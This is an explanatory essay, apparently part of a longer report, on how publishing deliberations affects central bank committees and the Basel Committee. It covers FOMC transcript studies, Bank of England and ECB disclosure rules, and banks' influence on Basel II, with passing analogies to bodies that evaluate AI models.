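Some of the change may be due to how the transcripts were edited. According to the Fed's page *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts*, staff began lightly editing speakers' words with the 1994 meetings to help readers follow. Cutting "yes" or "sorry, which chart?" lowers the count of statements and questions even if nobody behaves differently. Light editing is less likely to explain a 50% increase in the use of numbers, but economists were becoming more quantitative anyway. Hansen and colleagues point out that John Taylor's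 1993 paper on interest-rate policy may have made discussions more technical at every central bank.

### Newcomers and veterans

To separate publicity from everything else that changed after 1993, they used the prediction that reputation matters most to people who have yet to earn one. Publication should then change newcomers more than veterans, whereas editing, recessions and fashions in economics should affect both about equally. The second regression, a difference-in-differences, is

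$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \eta E_{it} + \phi (D_t \times E_{it}) + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$E_{it}$ is the number of years the member has worked in the Federal Reserve system. The new term $\delta_t$ absorbs anything that affected everyone at a given meeting, including the average effect of publication, so $D_t$ no longer appears alone. The term $\eta$ accounts for changes in how people talk as they gain experience. The main coefficient, $\phi$, measures how much the link between experience and behaviour shifted after the change. A negative $\phi$ means that $y$ increased more for newcomers than for veterans.

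For numbers cited in the economic discussion, $\phi$ is −0.21. Compared with a colleague who had 20 more years of experience, a newcomer therefore added 20 × 0.21 = 4.2 numbers per meeting, about half the earlier average of 8.32. The next table applies the same 20-year gap to other measures.

| Change for newcomers relative to veterans | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48.1% | +77.8% |
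| Share of time on data | +24.3% | +5.6% (not significant) |
| Statements | −6.4% (not significant) | −33.7% |
| Questions | −3.3% (not significant) | −52.1% |
| Overlap with the committee's topics | −7.0% | +5.5% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5% |

The last two rows depend on a topic model, an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each member's speech belongs to each group. Hansen and his co-authors used 40 topics and found which ones were associated with dissent in Meade's data. They then used what a member said on those topics to estimate how likely that member was to be dissenting.

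In the economic discussion, newcomers brought more data and raised subjects that their colleagues had not. After Greenspan made his proposal, they asked fewer questions, interrupted less and kept to the subjects everyone else was discussing. Hansen and colleagues interpret the first pattern as discipline and the second as conformity.

The evidence for better preparation is weaker than it looks. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by 47.5 percent relative to veterans', almost exactly as much as after the real change. The estimate is imprecise enough that the rise could be chance, and the researchers treat it as noise. Of the three other measures of quantitative talk, two moved the opposite way in this test and one barely moved, which supports that reading. But members who worry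 about readers might also quote more figures just to look prepared.

The evidence that newcomers suppressed dissent is also weaker than the table suggests. The 3.5 percent is a difference of about three percentage points in an estimated probability, and it is no longer significant when the topic model has 70 topics, the number that fits the transcripts best. Using Meade and Stasavage's own record of voiced dissent instead of the estimate gives a result in the same direction, but it is not significant either.

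Across all 19 members, the estimated chance of not dissenting fell by 1.3 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Meade and Stasavage, however, found that dissent declined. Their measure comes from a person reading what members said, while this estimate is based on the topics members spent time on. A member can talk about inflation in the way that dissenters usually do and still agree with the chairman. Newcomers may also have dissented a little less and veterans a little more, leaving the average unchanged. Levy's model, in which members who know their own ability take contrarian positions to show it, would explain the increase among veterans.

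The fall in newcomers' questions and interruptions is larger, and repeating the analysis with a false date for the move to publicity shows no significant change of that kind. Editing of the transcripts could explain the fall only if staff cut newcomers' short remarks more often than veterans'. The Fed's transcripts are therefore better evidence that publicity discourages people from thinking aloud than that it stops them from objecting. This loss could be serious for a committee judging a safety test, because a question such as "how do we know the model wasn't recognising the test?" may be more useful than a prepared dissent.

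### Who influenced whom

If newcomers brought more information but spoke less freely, their colleagues might have learned either more or less from them. Hansen and colleagues tried to find out by measuring influence. For every pair of members, they compared the topics that one raised in the economic discussion with those that the other took up in the policy discussion afterwards. They then scored each member by

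$$w_i = \sum_j W'_{ij} w_j$$

where $W'_{ij}$ is the scaled similarity between what $i$ said first and what $j$ said later. Because $w$ appears on both sides, a member scores highly when colleagues who score highly themselves go on to discuss the same things. Google's original method for ranking web pages works in much the same way, with links in place of shared topics.

They repeated the analysis from one meeting's policy discussion to the next meeting's. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, had written that arguments made at one meeting often had an effect at the following one. Because Greenspan effectively decided policy, they measured influence on him separately.

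After the change, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans by nearly every measure. Within a meeting, their influence on the whole committee rose by 1.8 to 6.7 percent, depending on how similarity was measured. From one meeting to the next, their influence on Greenspan rose by 1.6 to 12.4 percent. Hansen and colleagues concluded that discipline was at least as strong as conformity. In a summary of an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that transparency brought more information to the meeting even though it made the debate more sterile.

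The influence scores cannot show that interest-rate decisions improved, and the paper does not claim that they did. A committee can take up a newcomer's topic and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Shared topics also do not prove persuasion. If newcomers learned to stick to the chairman's usual topics, his next speech would resemble theirs and they would appear to have influenced him. This is a real risk for the scores that run from one policy discussion to the next, because newcomers were conforming more in those discussions. It is less of a risk for the scores within a meeting, because newcomers had moved away from their colleagues' topics in the economic discussion. However, the within-meeting scores give only weak evidence that newcomers influenced Greenspan, who was the most important person to persuade.

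So the evidence that discipline outweighed conformity is suggestive at best. But the results count against the claim that publication only does harm. If publication had merely made newcomers timid and repetitive, they should have become less useful to their colleagues, and there is no sign that they did.

### Conversations before the meeting

Transcripts cover only what people say in the meeting itself. Meyer recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor individually in the week before a meeting, explain his view of the economy and say which way he was leaning. Such visits would reduce recorded dissent because members would have argued their case, or lost it, before the meeting began, as in Swank and Visser's model of pre-meetings.

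Hansen and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that informal conversations outside the meetings explain their results. First, a federal open-government law discourages the whole committee from meeting informally. The law does not strictly bind the FOMC, but the committee stays close to its rules. Second, Greenspan visited the governors, who worked in the same buildings, while the regional presidents were scattered across the country. The main results became stronger when every governor except Greenspan was dropped from the data. The researchers suggest that presidents have more reason to worry about outside readers because they answer to their own boards as well as facing scrutiny from Congress.

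This makes it unlikely that private talks with governors produced the change, but it is weak evidence of how much real deliberation took place elsewhere. Nobody counted the chairman's visits before and after 1993, so publication may or may not have made them more common. The committee's official conference calls, which staff recorded, became rarer. Sixteen calls dealt with monetary policy or the state of the economy in the four years before the change, and five did in the four years after. Members may have switched to unrecorded calls, or a calmer economy may have given them less reason to talk between meetings.

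Greenspan's visits also differ from the pre-meetings in Swank and Visser's model, where members pool their doubts. Greenspan, the most powerful member, went from office to office telling the others what he thought. A member who disagreed would have had to tell him so in person, without allies present. University of Texas' *How the Fed makes decisions* (2025) attributes the committee's united front partly to the chair's power, and finds that disagreement is widespread even when members do not formally dissent.

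Deference on the FOMC also predates the published transcripts. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said in a 1987 book that a young president with "a family to feed" tended to oppose the governors more gently. He and his colleagues thought no outsider would ever read a word-for-word record of the meetings he was describing.

### The argument over the tape in 2026

Kevin Warsh, who became chairman in May 2026, thinks the transcripts have done more harm than good. In a 2023 interview, which Reuters described in *Curbing release of Fed meeting transcripts may improve debate* (2026), he said policymakers hedge because they do not want to look wrong in hindsight. He would record only a final round in which members explain their votes, and not the debate before it. He recommended the same arrangement to the Bank of England in 2014. Hansen and colleagues favour a similar split.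 They argue that people reading from prepared scripts have already done their thinking, so recording them does little to reduce candour.

Warsh's complaint about hindsight contradicts the simplest reputation models, in which policymakers speak candidly because they might be proved right. He argues that they are more afraid of being proved wrong, so they avoid committing to a view. The FOMC studies do not settle which response is more common, because counting topics and numbers cannot distinguish a firm opinion from a hedged one. Warsh sat on the committee only from 2006 to 2011, so he never saw it work without the prospect of publication.

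Donald Kohn, who was on the Fed's staff in 1993 and later became its vice chairman, told Reuters that publication had impeded discussion "to some extent", but that members also prepared more once they relied on written statements. He added that recent chairs' habit of hearing members' views before meetings also reduces spontaneity. Jerome Powell, Warsh's predecessor, canvassed his colleagues extensively before meetings. If Warsh stopped recording meetings but kept that habit, he might get little of the "good family fight" he says he wants.

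Turning off the tape would also revive the suspicions of 1993. Sarah Binder, a political scientist who has written a history of the Fed and Congress, told Reuters that people would start to wonder how members had reached their decision. The members who kept the tape running in November 1993 had the same worry. In 1995 one of them, Edward Boehne of Philadelphia, said the recording of the October 15 call had helped the Fed by showing there had been no conspiracy.

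At his first press conference as chairman, Warsh announced a review of the Fed's practices (Federal Reserve, 2026, *Chairman Warsh's Press Conference*). He had already shortened the statement that follows each meeting, and *Warsh's gamble* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that he had also removed its guidance about future interest rates. Robert Hetzel, a former official of the Richmond Fed, wants more disclosure. *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency* (Koroes, 2026) reports that he argued in October that the Fed should publish its transcripts sooner, along with the staff briefings that members receive before each meeting. Releasing the briefings would let readers see what members had been told and how they interpreted it. Releasing the transcripts sooner would probably strengthen members' incentives both to prepare and to keep quiet, but nobody can say by how much, because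 the Fed has used the same five-year lag from the start.

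## How the Bank of England and the European Central Bank publish their discussions

A committee that sets interest rates must decide which parts of its meetings to record, whether to include names, and how long to wait before publishing the record. The Fed records the whole meeting, names every speaker and waits five years to publish. The Bank of England keeps no recording of its early discussions but publishes a signed statement from each member the day after the vote. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a summary within weeks, without names or votes.

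### The tapes in London

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) has nine members, five from inside the Bank and four whom the Chancellor of the Exchequer appoints from outside. They disagree openly. By late 2014, about half of their meetings had had at least one dissenting vote. The governor had been outvoted nine times, while neither Greenspan nor his successor at the Fed, Ben Bernanke, was ever outvoted.

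In March 2014 Andrew Tyrie, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, asked why the Bank of England did not publish transcripts of its meetings as the Federal Reserve did. LSE's *Warsh Review why too much transparency is a bad thing* (2014) traces the subsequent reform to his question. The Bank confirmed that staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, then deleted the tapes. It asked Kevin Warsh to advise on whether to keep them.

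Warsh (2014) based the advice in *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* on recordings of the committee's meetings, interviews with everyone who had served on it since 2007, and academic research. He heard a sharp difference between the two days of each meeting. On the first day, members puzzled over the data together, tested one another's explanations and discarded some. On the second, they took turns explaining their votes, sometimes picking the figures that suited their case. Warsh called the first kind of discussion inquiry and the second advocacy, terms he took from the management scholars David Garvin and Michael Roberto, who hold that inquiry tends to lead to better decisions.

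He recommended that the Bank stop recording the first day and describe that day's arguments more fully in the minutes. The Bank could publish transcripts of the second day, when members had already done most of their thinking, after five to ten years, together with the staff briefings.

Warsh admitted that there was no exact way to choose the lag. British business cycles had lasted about six years on average since 1955, and MPC members had served for about five. With a lag of five to ten years, readers could judge a decision after the cycle had ended, and members could change their minds during the cycle without having their earlier words quoted back at them. Unlike APSA's task force, Warsh wanted the transcripts to appear while many members still had a job or a reputation at stake.

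His comparison of the two days does not show that publication would have harmed the first day's discussion. Members expected staff to delete both tapes, yet they still gave set speeches on the second day, so the difference probably came mostly from the different tasks on each day. He based his concern about publication on his own years at the Fed and on studies of its transcripts, including Meade and Stasavage's count, in which dissenting opinions from voting members fell from 48 to 27. He also warned against assuming that the MPC, with its habit of individual voting, would react as the Fed had.

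Warsh advised against the same rules for the Bank's other two policy committees. The board that supervises individual banks works mostly from confidential company data, and publishing its doubts about a bank could destabilise that bank. The Financial Policy Committee looks for unlikely disasters. If its members do their job well, the disasters they fear most never happen, so readers of an old transcript can't tell whether those fears were justified. A body that tests AI models would face both problems.

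The Bank of England (2014) accepted Warsh's recommendations and chose to publish transcripts after eight years, starting with the meeting of March 2015. It went further than he had asked by publishing the minutes with the policy decision instead of two weeks later. To leave time for writing the minutes, it split the meeting into three sessions. Members discuss the economy on a Thursday, debate policy the following Monday and vote on the Wednesday, a day before the announcement. Staff transcribe only the Monday and Wednesday sessions.

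The Bank of England published the first transcripts of its Monetary Policy Committee meetings in January 2024, according to its *2015 Monetary Policy Committee documentation* (2024). It releases transcripts a calendar year at a time, so some stay unpublished for nearly nine years.

The Thursday session is in effect an official pre-meeting. Members who are used to voting against one another are less likely than those in Swank and Visser's model to use it to agree on a united front, but anyone who wants to keep an awkward argument off the record can raise it on Thursday.

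### Signed statements

In November 2025 the minutes of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee began to include a paragraph from each member under their own name. Bailey (2025), in *Monetary Policy Press Conference*, presented this as part of the Bank's response to Bernanke's review of its forecasting.

The committee voted five to four that month to keep the rate at 4 percent. According to the minutes in the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025), four of the five members who voted to hold thought that inflation might persist. The fifth, the governor Andrew Bailey, found the case for lower inflation more convincing but wanted to see more than one month of good data. Readers could therefore tell that Bailey's vote had decided the outcome and what would change his mind. Another member, Alan Taylor, wrote that he disagreed with the committee's central forecast.

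The summary of the discussion still refers only to "some members" and "other members", so outsiders cannot tell who persuaded whom. Members also write their paragraphs for publication, so the paragraphs are better evidence of how each member justifies a vote than of what that member said in the meeting. Investors reacted largely positively, according to the Bank of England's *Minutes of the Market Participants Group meeting* (2025), but they mainly want to predict interest rates and are poorly placed to judge whether the discussion has become more or less candid.

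There is little sign so far that committee members find it harder to abandon a view they have signed. *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that the committee voted eight to one in November 2026 to raise the rate to 4 percent. Only three of the nine had previously wanted a rise, so a net five votes had changed. A single meeting proves little, since strong enough news will change most people's minds under any rules.

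### What happened when Sweden named its speakers

No one can repeat the Fed study in London, because the Bank deleted its older tapes and the transcripts begin only with the reform. Gorduza, Silva Paranhos and Yotzov (2026), in *Narratives under the microscope*, used a language model to score 258 statements from 29 meetings between 2015 and 2017. They found that members' views on growth and inflation predicted votes for higher rates, while only their views on growth explained votes for a cut. But members made all these statements under the new rules, so the study can't show whether the rules changed anything. The signed paragraphs are only a year old.

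The closest evidence comes from Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank. Until May 2007, its minutes used phrases such as "one member considered". From June, they named the members, and the Riksbank published the minutes about ten days after each meeting. *The effect of increased transparency on an individualistic monetary policy committee* (Apel, Blix Grimaldi and colleagues, 2026) compared 59 meetings before the change with 66 after it. After the change, members put more effort into explaining their views, interacted less with one another, and referred more often to their own earlier statements.

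The minutes contain 1,079 separate contributions from the earlier meetings, about 18 per meeting, and 908 from the later ones, about 14 per meeting. Part of that fall may come from how staff wrote the minutes, which are summaries and not transcripts. The researchers also could not reliably tell who had spoken in the unnamed minutes, so they could not follow individuals as Hansen and colleagues did at the Fed. Apel and colleagues try to allow for the Riksbank's publication of a forecast of its own interest rate, which started in February 2007, and for the financial crisis, which began soon afterwards.

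An earlier confidential survey found that Swedish members usually knew how they would vote when they arrived at the final meeting. Most of the substantive discussion took place at preparatory meetings in the weeks before. A drop in interaction at the final meeting may therefore have done little harm, though the same drop at an earlier stage could have been damaging.

People disagree about whether greater consistency is good. Martin Flodén, who served on the Swedish board for eleven years, thought that minutes that named speakers stopped members from changing position without a good reason, and that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. Charles Goodhart and Jean-Charles Rochet, who evaluated Swedish policy for 2005 to 2010, complained that the meetings had become "something of a spectator sport" and might exaggerate divisions.

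### Why the ECB leaves out the names

The ECB's Governing Council sets interest rates for the euro area. In 2025 its 26 members were the six members of the Executive Board and the heads of 20 national central banks. For its first 16 years it published no account of its meetings. An ECB official explained in March 2015 that the new institution had wanted to speak with one voice. Commentators called even slight differences between its members a "cacophony", but often praised disagreement at the Bank of England as a sign of rich discussion.

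The ECB began publishing accounts of its meetings in 2015. Mario Draghi, then its president, had argued for them, saying people would respond better to a policy if they knew the reasons for it. But AP reported that he insisted on leaving out names to protect members from pressure in their home countries. The full minutes stay confidential for 30 years, so the minutes of the first interest-rate decisions for the euro, made in 1999, should become public in about 2029.

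Wim Duisenberg, the ECB's first president, had made the same case in 2003. In a statement quoted by the think tank Bruegel, he said that members with identifiable votes "would come under pressure from their national governments or parliaments". Gersbach and Hahn explain why in *Should ECB minutes be published*. National governments appoint the governors of the national central banks, who can serve another term, unlike the members of the Executive Board. Euro area countries sometimes need different interest rates. If a government can see how its governor voted, it can make reappointment depend on a vote for the national interest.

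The Bank of England publishes the votes of the MPC's outside members even though the Chancellor can reappoint them, so reappointment by a government can't be the whole problem with publishing votes at the ECB. The MPC's members set a rate for one country, while an ECB governor may have to vote for a rate that suits the euro area but hurts the country whose government appointed him. Longer terms without reappointment would reduce the pressure on ECB governors and make secrecy less necessary, though a governor might still hope for another job at home.

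Leaving out names gives only partial protection. At a press conference in 2025, Christine Lagarde, the ECB's current president, identified Robert Holzmann of Austria as the one member who had not supported a decision. A government can also ask its governor how he voted, although it can't check the answer.

Many ECB governors take the danger of political pressure seriously. When they considered publishing anonymous interest-rate forecasts, as the Fed does, some feared that politicians would try to work out which forecast came from their own country's governor, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB governors fear political pressure over Fed style dot plot* (2024). While the minutes remain closed, it is hard to test whether governments would exert much pressure.

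### What readers of the accounts cannot learn

Critics found the ECB's first accounts uninformative. The World Economic Forum's *What do ECB minutes really tell us?* (2015) objected that they left out the give-and-take of the discussion, so readers could not learn why one view had prevailed, how large the majority was, or whether the council had voted. In 2024 the accounts were still often vague about how many members supported a view.

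This also makes it harder to hold the president to account. After Draghi pushed through a package of measures in September 2019, many national governors felt "outsmarted and divided", ECB sources told MNI. Some in the bank wanted rules requiring a vote, because decisions may have gone through without a formal count once a majority seemed clear. A president who sums up members' views has considerable power, and outsiders cannot check that summary if the published account has no numbers.

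In *ECB should vote in favour of transparency to improve trust*, the economist Barry Eichengreen argues that the ECB should publish its votes and minutes, and later its transcripts. He says the ECB owes this to the public, and that publishing votes would help investors anticipate policy. Central Banking's *Should the ECB disclose governing council members' votes?* reports that some former officials think disclosure would also reduce leaks and conflicting statements, while others say anonymity lets governors speak freely and reach consensus.

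Holzmann said in Bloomberg's *ECB's Rebel Voice Bows Out With Plea for Greater Transparency* that colleagues had often agreed with him on substance in informal talks but not backed him on the decision. His account suggests that people can speak freely without feeling free to vote the same way. A lone dissenter may overestimate how many people secretly agree with him, but if Holzmann is right, the pressure to conform came from inside the council, and leaving names out of the accounts did not remove it.

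Holzmann suggested publishing a summary of the views that differ from the ECB president's. The ECB could also publish the number of votes on each side without naming the voters. This would show the size of the majority but not how each member voted, unless the vote was unanimous.

There is even less quantitative evidence on the ECB's reform than on the Bank of England's. Researchers have no public record of meetings before 2015 to compare with the accounts, and the accounts don't show who said what.

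### The three banks compared

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | European Central Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with published transcripts | The whole meeting | Policy debate and vote, but not the earlier discussion | None |
| First account of the discussion | Minutes after three weeks, with views unnamed | Minutes with the decision, including a signed paragraph from each member | Account after about four weeks, with views unnamed |
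| Individual votes | Published by name | Published by name | Not published |
| Release of the fullest record | Transcripts after five years | Transcripts after eight years | Minutes after 30 years |

The Bank of England is the most open of the three about how members justify their votes, and it is also the most deliberate in protecting the discussion before the vote. Fehrler and Hughes's voters did not stay honest under a similar mix of private discussion and published votes, but MPC members, unlike those voters, have to answer to Parliament if inflation misses its target.

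The ECB protects individual members more than the other two banks do because those members owe their jobs to parties with conflicting interests. A committee whose members are not appointed this way could not use that reason to keep its votes secret.

If the Fed adopts Warsh's plan for its own meetings, researchers can check whether members' final explanations change, but they will have no transcript of the debate he hopes to make more candid.

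## The Basel Committee and bank capital rules agreed behind closed doors

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision drafts international rules on how banks must protect themselves against losses. It can only recommend these rules, which its members must then turn into law at home, whereas an interest-rate committee's vote takes effect within days. The members negotiate in private and rely on large banks for data, much as an AI standards body would rely on labs. Because their decisions can also save or cost those banks billions, the Committee is a better place than a central bank to look for regulatory capture.

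Central bank governors founded the Basel Committee in 1974, the same year that the collapses of Herstatt Bank in Germany and Franklin National Bank in New York showed that a banking crisis could cross borders. It meets at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, Switzerland. According to *Bank Capital Reforms* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the Committee has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all of them central banks or bank supervisors. Four are American: the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that finance ministers and central bankers agree on the political agenda through the G20, and the Financial Stability Board sets priorities for the bodies that write standards.

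### Rules without legal force

A bank's capital is mostly its shareholders' money. When loans go bad, capital absorbs the loss before depositors and other creditors do. Banks would rather hold less capital because borrowing is cheaper.

The Committee's first capital accord, Basel I, dates from 1988. It required

$$\frac{\text{capital}}{\sum_i w_i A_i} \geq 8\%$$

where $A_i$ is the value of an asset and $w_i$ is its risk weight. Ordinary company loans had a weight of 100 percent and government bonds a weight of 0. A bank therefore needed 8 million dollars of capital for 100 million dollars of company loans, and none for the same amount of government bonds. Halving a weight halves the capital a bank needs for that asset, so banks care a great deal about the weights and about who sets them.

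The accord had no legal force, and neither does anything the Committee has agreed since. American Banker's *Regulators highlight benefits of international regulatory accords* quotes Michael Gibson, a senior Fed official, telling Congress that "nothing that's agreed in Basel or developed there is binding".

More than 100 countries adopted Basel I all the same. Barr and Miller (2006), in *Global Administrative Law*, explain that many had little choice. Banks could operate in the United States, Britain, Japan or the European Union only if their home country met the standard. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank also came to treat adoption as a sign of sound policy, which mattered to governments that needed loans. The Committee's own members had a different motive. Lall (2009), in *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed*, traces the accord to complaints from American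 banks that their Japanese rivals held much less capital.

All of these pressures depend on a published text. The IMF can compare a country's rules with the accord without knowing who argued for what, because the accord is public.

### What the members keep to themselves

The Committee's internal regulations, which members adopted by consensus in 2013, make its discussions and the papers and analyses behind them confidential. Staff comply voluntarily and don't sign confidentiality agreements. US officials told GAO that confidentiality promotes open and honest dialogue. They said agency staff have to be able to explain their superiors' positions, and that the Committee doesn't want the public to see draft positions it may never adopt.

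This testimony comes from people who work under the arrangement, and there are no open Basel meetings to compare with the closed ones. It also concerns candour between agencies more than between individuals. The FDIC requires its staff to take notes at Committee meetings and share them with managers, so if an official voices doubts there about the FDIC's position, her managers may learn of it.

The regulations set no formal penalty for a breach of confidentiality. The Committee could cut a member off from its shared documents or expel it, but GAO found no public notice of any such action, and US officials knew of no breach by their own staff. Home agencies can discipline staff who leak, and some disclosures can lead to civil or criminal penalties. Still, members seem to maintain confidentiality mostly because they meet every quarter and want to remain members.

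Bank data have stronger protection. Before the Committee settles a standard, it estimates how much capital the standard would require from real banks. Banks supply the figures voluntarily, and the Fed removes the names from American data before passing the data on. Everyone who works on such a study signs an agreement to keep the data confidential even after the study ends, not to take them off the premises of the Bank for International Settlements, and not to use them for their own agency's purposes. US officials told GAO that without these promises, banks might refuse to supply the data, and the Committee could not assess the effect of its rules. That is a good reason to protect the data, but it doesn't justify closing the discussion, because the Committee could publish who argued for what without revealing any bank's balance sheet.

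An agency can release confidential records later only if it has kept them. The Fed and the FDIC tell staff to document their Committee work. The OCC did not count Committee papers as records until staff used them to draft an American rule, which could be years later. For example, its staff wrote papers on the final Basel III standards in 2017 and 2019, but the first American proposal to apply those standards came in 2023. GAO warned that staff might not keep documents the OCC would need to write its own rules or account for its work in Basel. The OCC agreed to issue guidance by April 2026.

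From 2019 to 2024 the American agencies received only three Freedom of Information Act requests for these papers, out of more than 16,000 on all subjects. Two went to the Fed, one about the Basel III standards and one about a task force on climate risk. The Fed found relevant documents but withheld them as confidential business information and internal deliberation. The FDIC received the third, for data on the effects of Basel I, which was by then more than 30 years old, and supplied the data. OCC officials suggested that consultation with the industry might explain why there were so few requests. If so, the people best able to use the papers already knew much of their contents.

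Even GAO, Congress's auditor, saw only part of the record. Its *Bank Capital Reforms* (2025) examines how the American agencies negotiated the last part of Basel III between 2011 and 2019. GAO read nearly 600 internal agency documents for the study, but none of the Committee's own confidential papers. The agencies judged their negotiating positions too sensitive to publish, so GAO removed them from the public version. As a result, what the Fed had wanted from Basel in 2011 was still secret in early 2025, when its policymakers' 2019 discussions of interest rates were already public. Congressional committees can see more, since the Fed, the FDIC and the OCC all say they would answer a formal request.

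### How banks' own models got into Basel II

By the late 1990s Basel I looked crude. A loan to a large, secure company had the same risk weight as a customer's overdraft, so a bank could earn more on the same capital by choosing the riskier loan. The Committee announced a review in September 1998. One stated aim of the first draft, published in June 1999, was to keep at least as much capital in the banking system as before.

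Lall, then a researcher at Oxford, argues that large international banks captured the review. He attributes this mainly to timing, because the banks that learned of the Committee's plans first could shape the early drafts, which became harder to undo at each later stage. His clearest example is the rule that lets banks use their own risk models.

Under this rule, a bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default and, in the advanced version, how much the bank would lose if that happened. It enters these estimates into a formula set by regulators to calculate the capital it must hold. Lower estimates reduce that amount, so the bank benefits when its own estimates are low.

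The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a Washington-based group of large American and European banks, began lobbying in November 1997 for capital rules that would let banks use their own assessments of credit risk. Regulators were sceptical. Bank of England staff saw "significant hurdles" in 1998, and two Fed economists found that the rating systems of large American banks were far less advanced than people assumed. The Basel Committee's June 1999 draft relied mainly on credit ratings from outside agencies and included only a few paragraphs on letting "some sophisticated banks" use their own ratings.

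That same month the IIF set up a committee to make recommendations on the new accord. In 2000 the committee published a report urging regulators to accept banks' own ratings, and by the middle of the year the Basel Committee's members seem to have come to agree. Their working group on credit risk then began working informally with the IIF on the details. The second draft, in January 2001, set out the whole approach, and the text on credit risk barely changed before the final accord of 2004.

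Lall attributes the IIF's early access to personal contacts. Peter Cooke, a former chairman of the Basel Committee, had helped found the IIF. William McDonough, who chaired the Committee during much of the review, had spent 22 years at a Chicago bank and was a close associate of the IIF's managing director. IIF working groups helped many of the Committee's subcommittees with drafting.

Smaller banks understood what was happening only when the second draft appeared. "We didn't get involved until quite a late stage," said the vice president of an association of American community banks. By then the large banks had convinced the Committee. Midwest Bank, a regional lender, protested that the few banks able to use models would hold less capital against the same assets than 99 percent of American institutions. The central banks of India and China also objected. When five emerging economies complained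 at a closed meeting in Cape Town in 2002, McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

The large banks got what they had hoped for. An official study in 2006 estimated that banks using the most advanced approach would need between 7.1 and 26.7 percent less capital, while banks on the standard approach would need 1.7 percent more. The final accord omitted the 1999 aim of preserving the overall level of capital.

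Lall finds the same pattern in three other areas, where trade associations for derivatives and securitisation (bundling loans and selling claims on the bundle) were also active.

| Subject | The Committee's first proposal | What the industry asked for | What the Committee adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loans | Weights that depend on outside credit ratings | Recognition of large banks' own models | Own models for banks that qualify |
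| Credit derivatives | An extra capital charge | No extra charge | No extra charge, from 2001 |
| Trading losses | A standard formula (1993) | Banks' own models | Own models from the mid-1990s, kept in Basel II |
| Top-rated securitised loans | A risk weight of 20 percent | Lower weights | 7 percent on senior claims, for banks using models |

The cut from 20 to 7 percent reduced the capital required against 100 million dollars of top-rated securitised loans from 1.6 million dollars to 560,000. Lall notes that such highly rated claims caused some of the biggest losses in the crisis that began in 2007.

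A run of lobbying victories like this is hard to explain by chance, and one former member of the Committee admitted that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks". But all four cases are industry wins. To show that banks controlled the process, Lall would also need to count the requests the Committee turned down.

Lall also calls Basel II an underlying cause of the financial crisis, which is the weakest part of his argument. European countries began to enforce the accord only in 2007, and the United States had not done so when he was writing in 2009. He replies that banks had prepared for it for years. The British mortgage lender Northern Rock did raise its dividend just before it collapsed, and its chief executive said that Basel II had left it with surplus capital. But Lall himself says that low American interest rates set off the housing bubble, and one lender's dividend doesn't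 show how much Basel II added to it.

### Secrecy, access and expertise

Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, used archives and interviews with participants to test the claim that Basel II was a case of regulatory capture. He agreed that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the process, but found that access did not always bring influence, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. He concluded that influence depended on circumstances, and that treating capture as all or nothing misdescribes it.

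Young had already studied these lobbying campaigns in his doctoral thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010). His conclusion contradicts Lall's broader claim that large banks systematically manipulated the accord, though Lall could still be right about banks' own models. But stricter rules do not prove that regulators were independent, since a large bank may welcome a demanding standard that its smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

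Commain (2022) sets out a more exact test in a study of 29 issues in Basel III. Lobbyists had influence only if the policy shifted, the lobby got what it wanted, and a causal path connects the two. On banks' own models, the policy clearly shifted and the IIF got what it wanted. The causal path is less certain, because the Committee may have agreed with the banks' arguments on their merits. Even critics of the banks thought Basel I's weights were crude. Minutes from 2000 might show which arguments persuaded the members, but outsiders can't read them. Lall writes that nobody on the Committee questioned the models for trading losses in 1999, yet he also says that its meetings leave no public record. Without one, neither the critics nor the Committee can prove whether capture occurred.

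Secrecy probably explains less of the outcome than unequal access does. Anyone who read the Committee's published 1999 draft could see that banks' own ratings were under consideration. The weaknesses of models were also public. In December 1998 the IMF criticised banks' models of trading losses for giving too little weight to extreme events. Bankers Trust, an American bank, reported that on five days in one quarter it had lost more than its model predicted for one day in a hundred. But outsiders could not see the informal drafting that expanded a few paragraphs into a full system between mid-2000 and January 2001. Published minutes might have given the smaller banks about six months' more warning.

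Emerging economies had a liaison group during the Basel II talks but no seat on the Committee. Publishing minutes would not have given them a place in the drafting groups. The Committee could have offered them one while still excluding everyone else, which is close to Chambers's remedy of including every point of view in the private discussion.

Lack of expertise is a separate barrier. Gonzalez-Watty (2016), in *The Quest for Accountability in Transnational Regulatory Networks*, describes a magazine that collected more than 8,000 letters from the public about the financial industry after the 2008 crisis. He contrasts the letters with the work of the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, who argued in regulators' terms that a bank's equity could still be as low as 3 percent of its assets. He suggests that regulators are more likely to respond to critics who use their technical language.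 Publishing more documents does little for people who can't follow them. But the Reserve Bank of India and Midwest Bank, which objected in 2001, had the expertise to understand very well what the new rule would do to them. Their objections failed because they came too late.

### Stricter rules from the same closed meetings

Closed meetings do not always produce weak rules. Lall's title predicted that Basel III would fail as Basel II had, but the Committee strengthened capital requirements in 2010, and its 2017 and 2019 standards took back some of the freedom it had given banks to use their own models. It still met in private, and large banks still had good access to regulators. GAO found that the Fed called five meetings with the largest American banks between February 2015 and June 2016, and that the OCC held more than 20 with banks or industry associations between 2016 and 2019.

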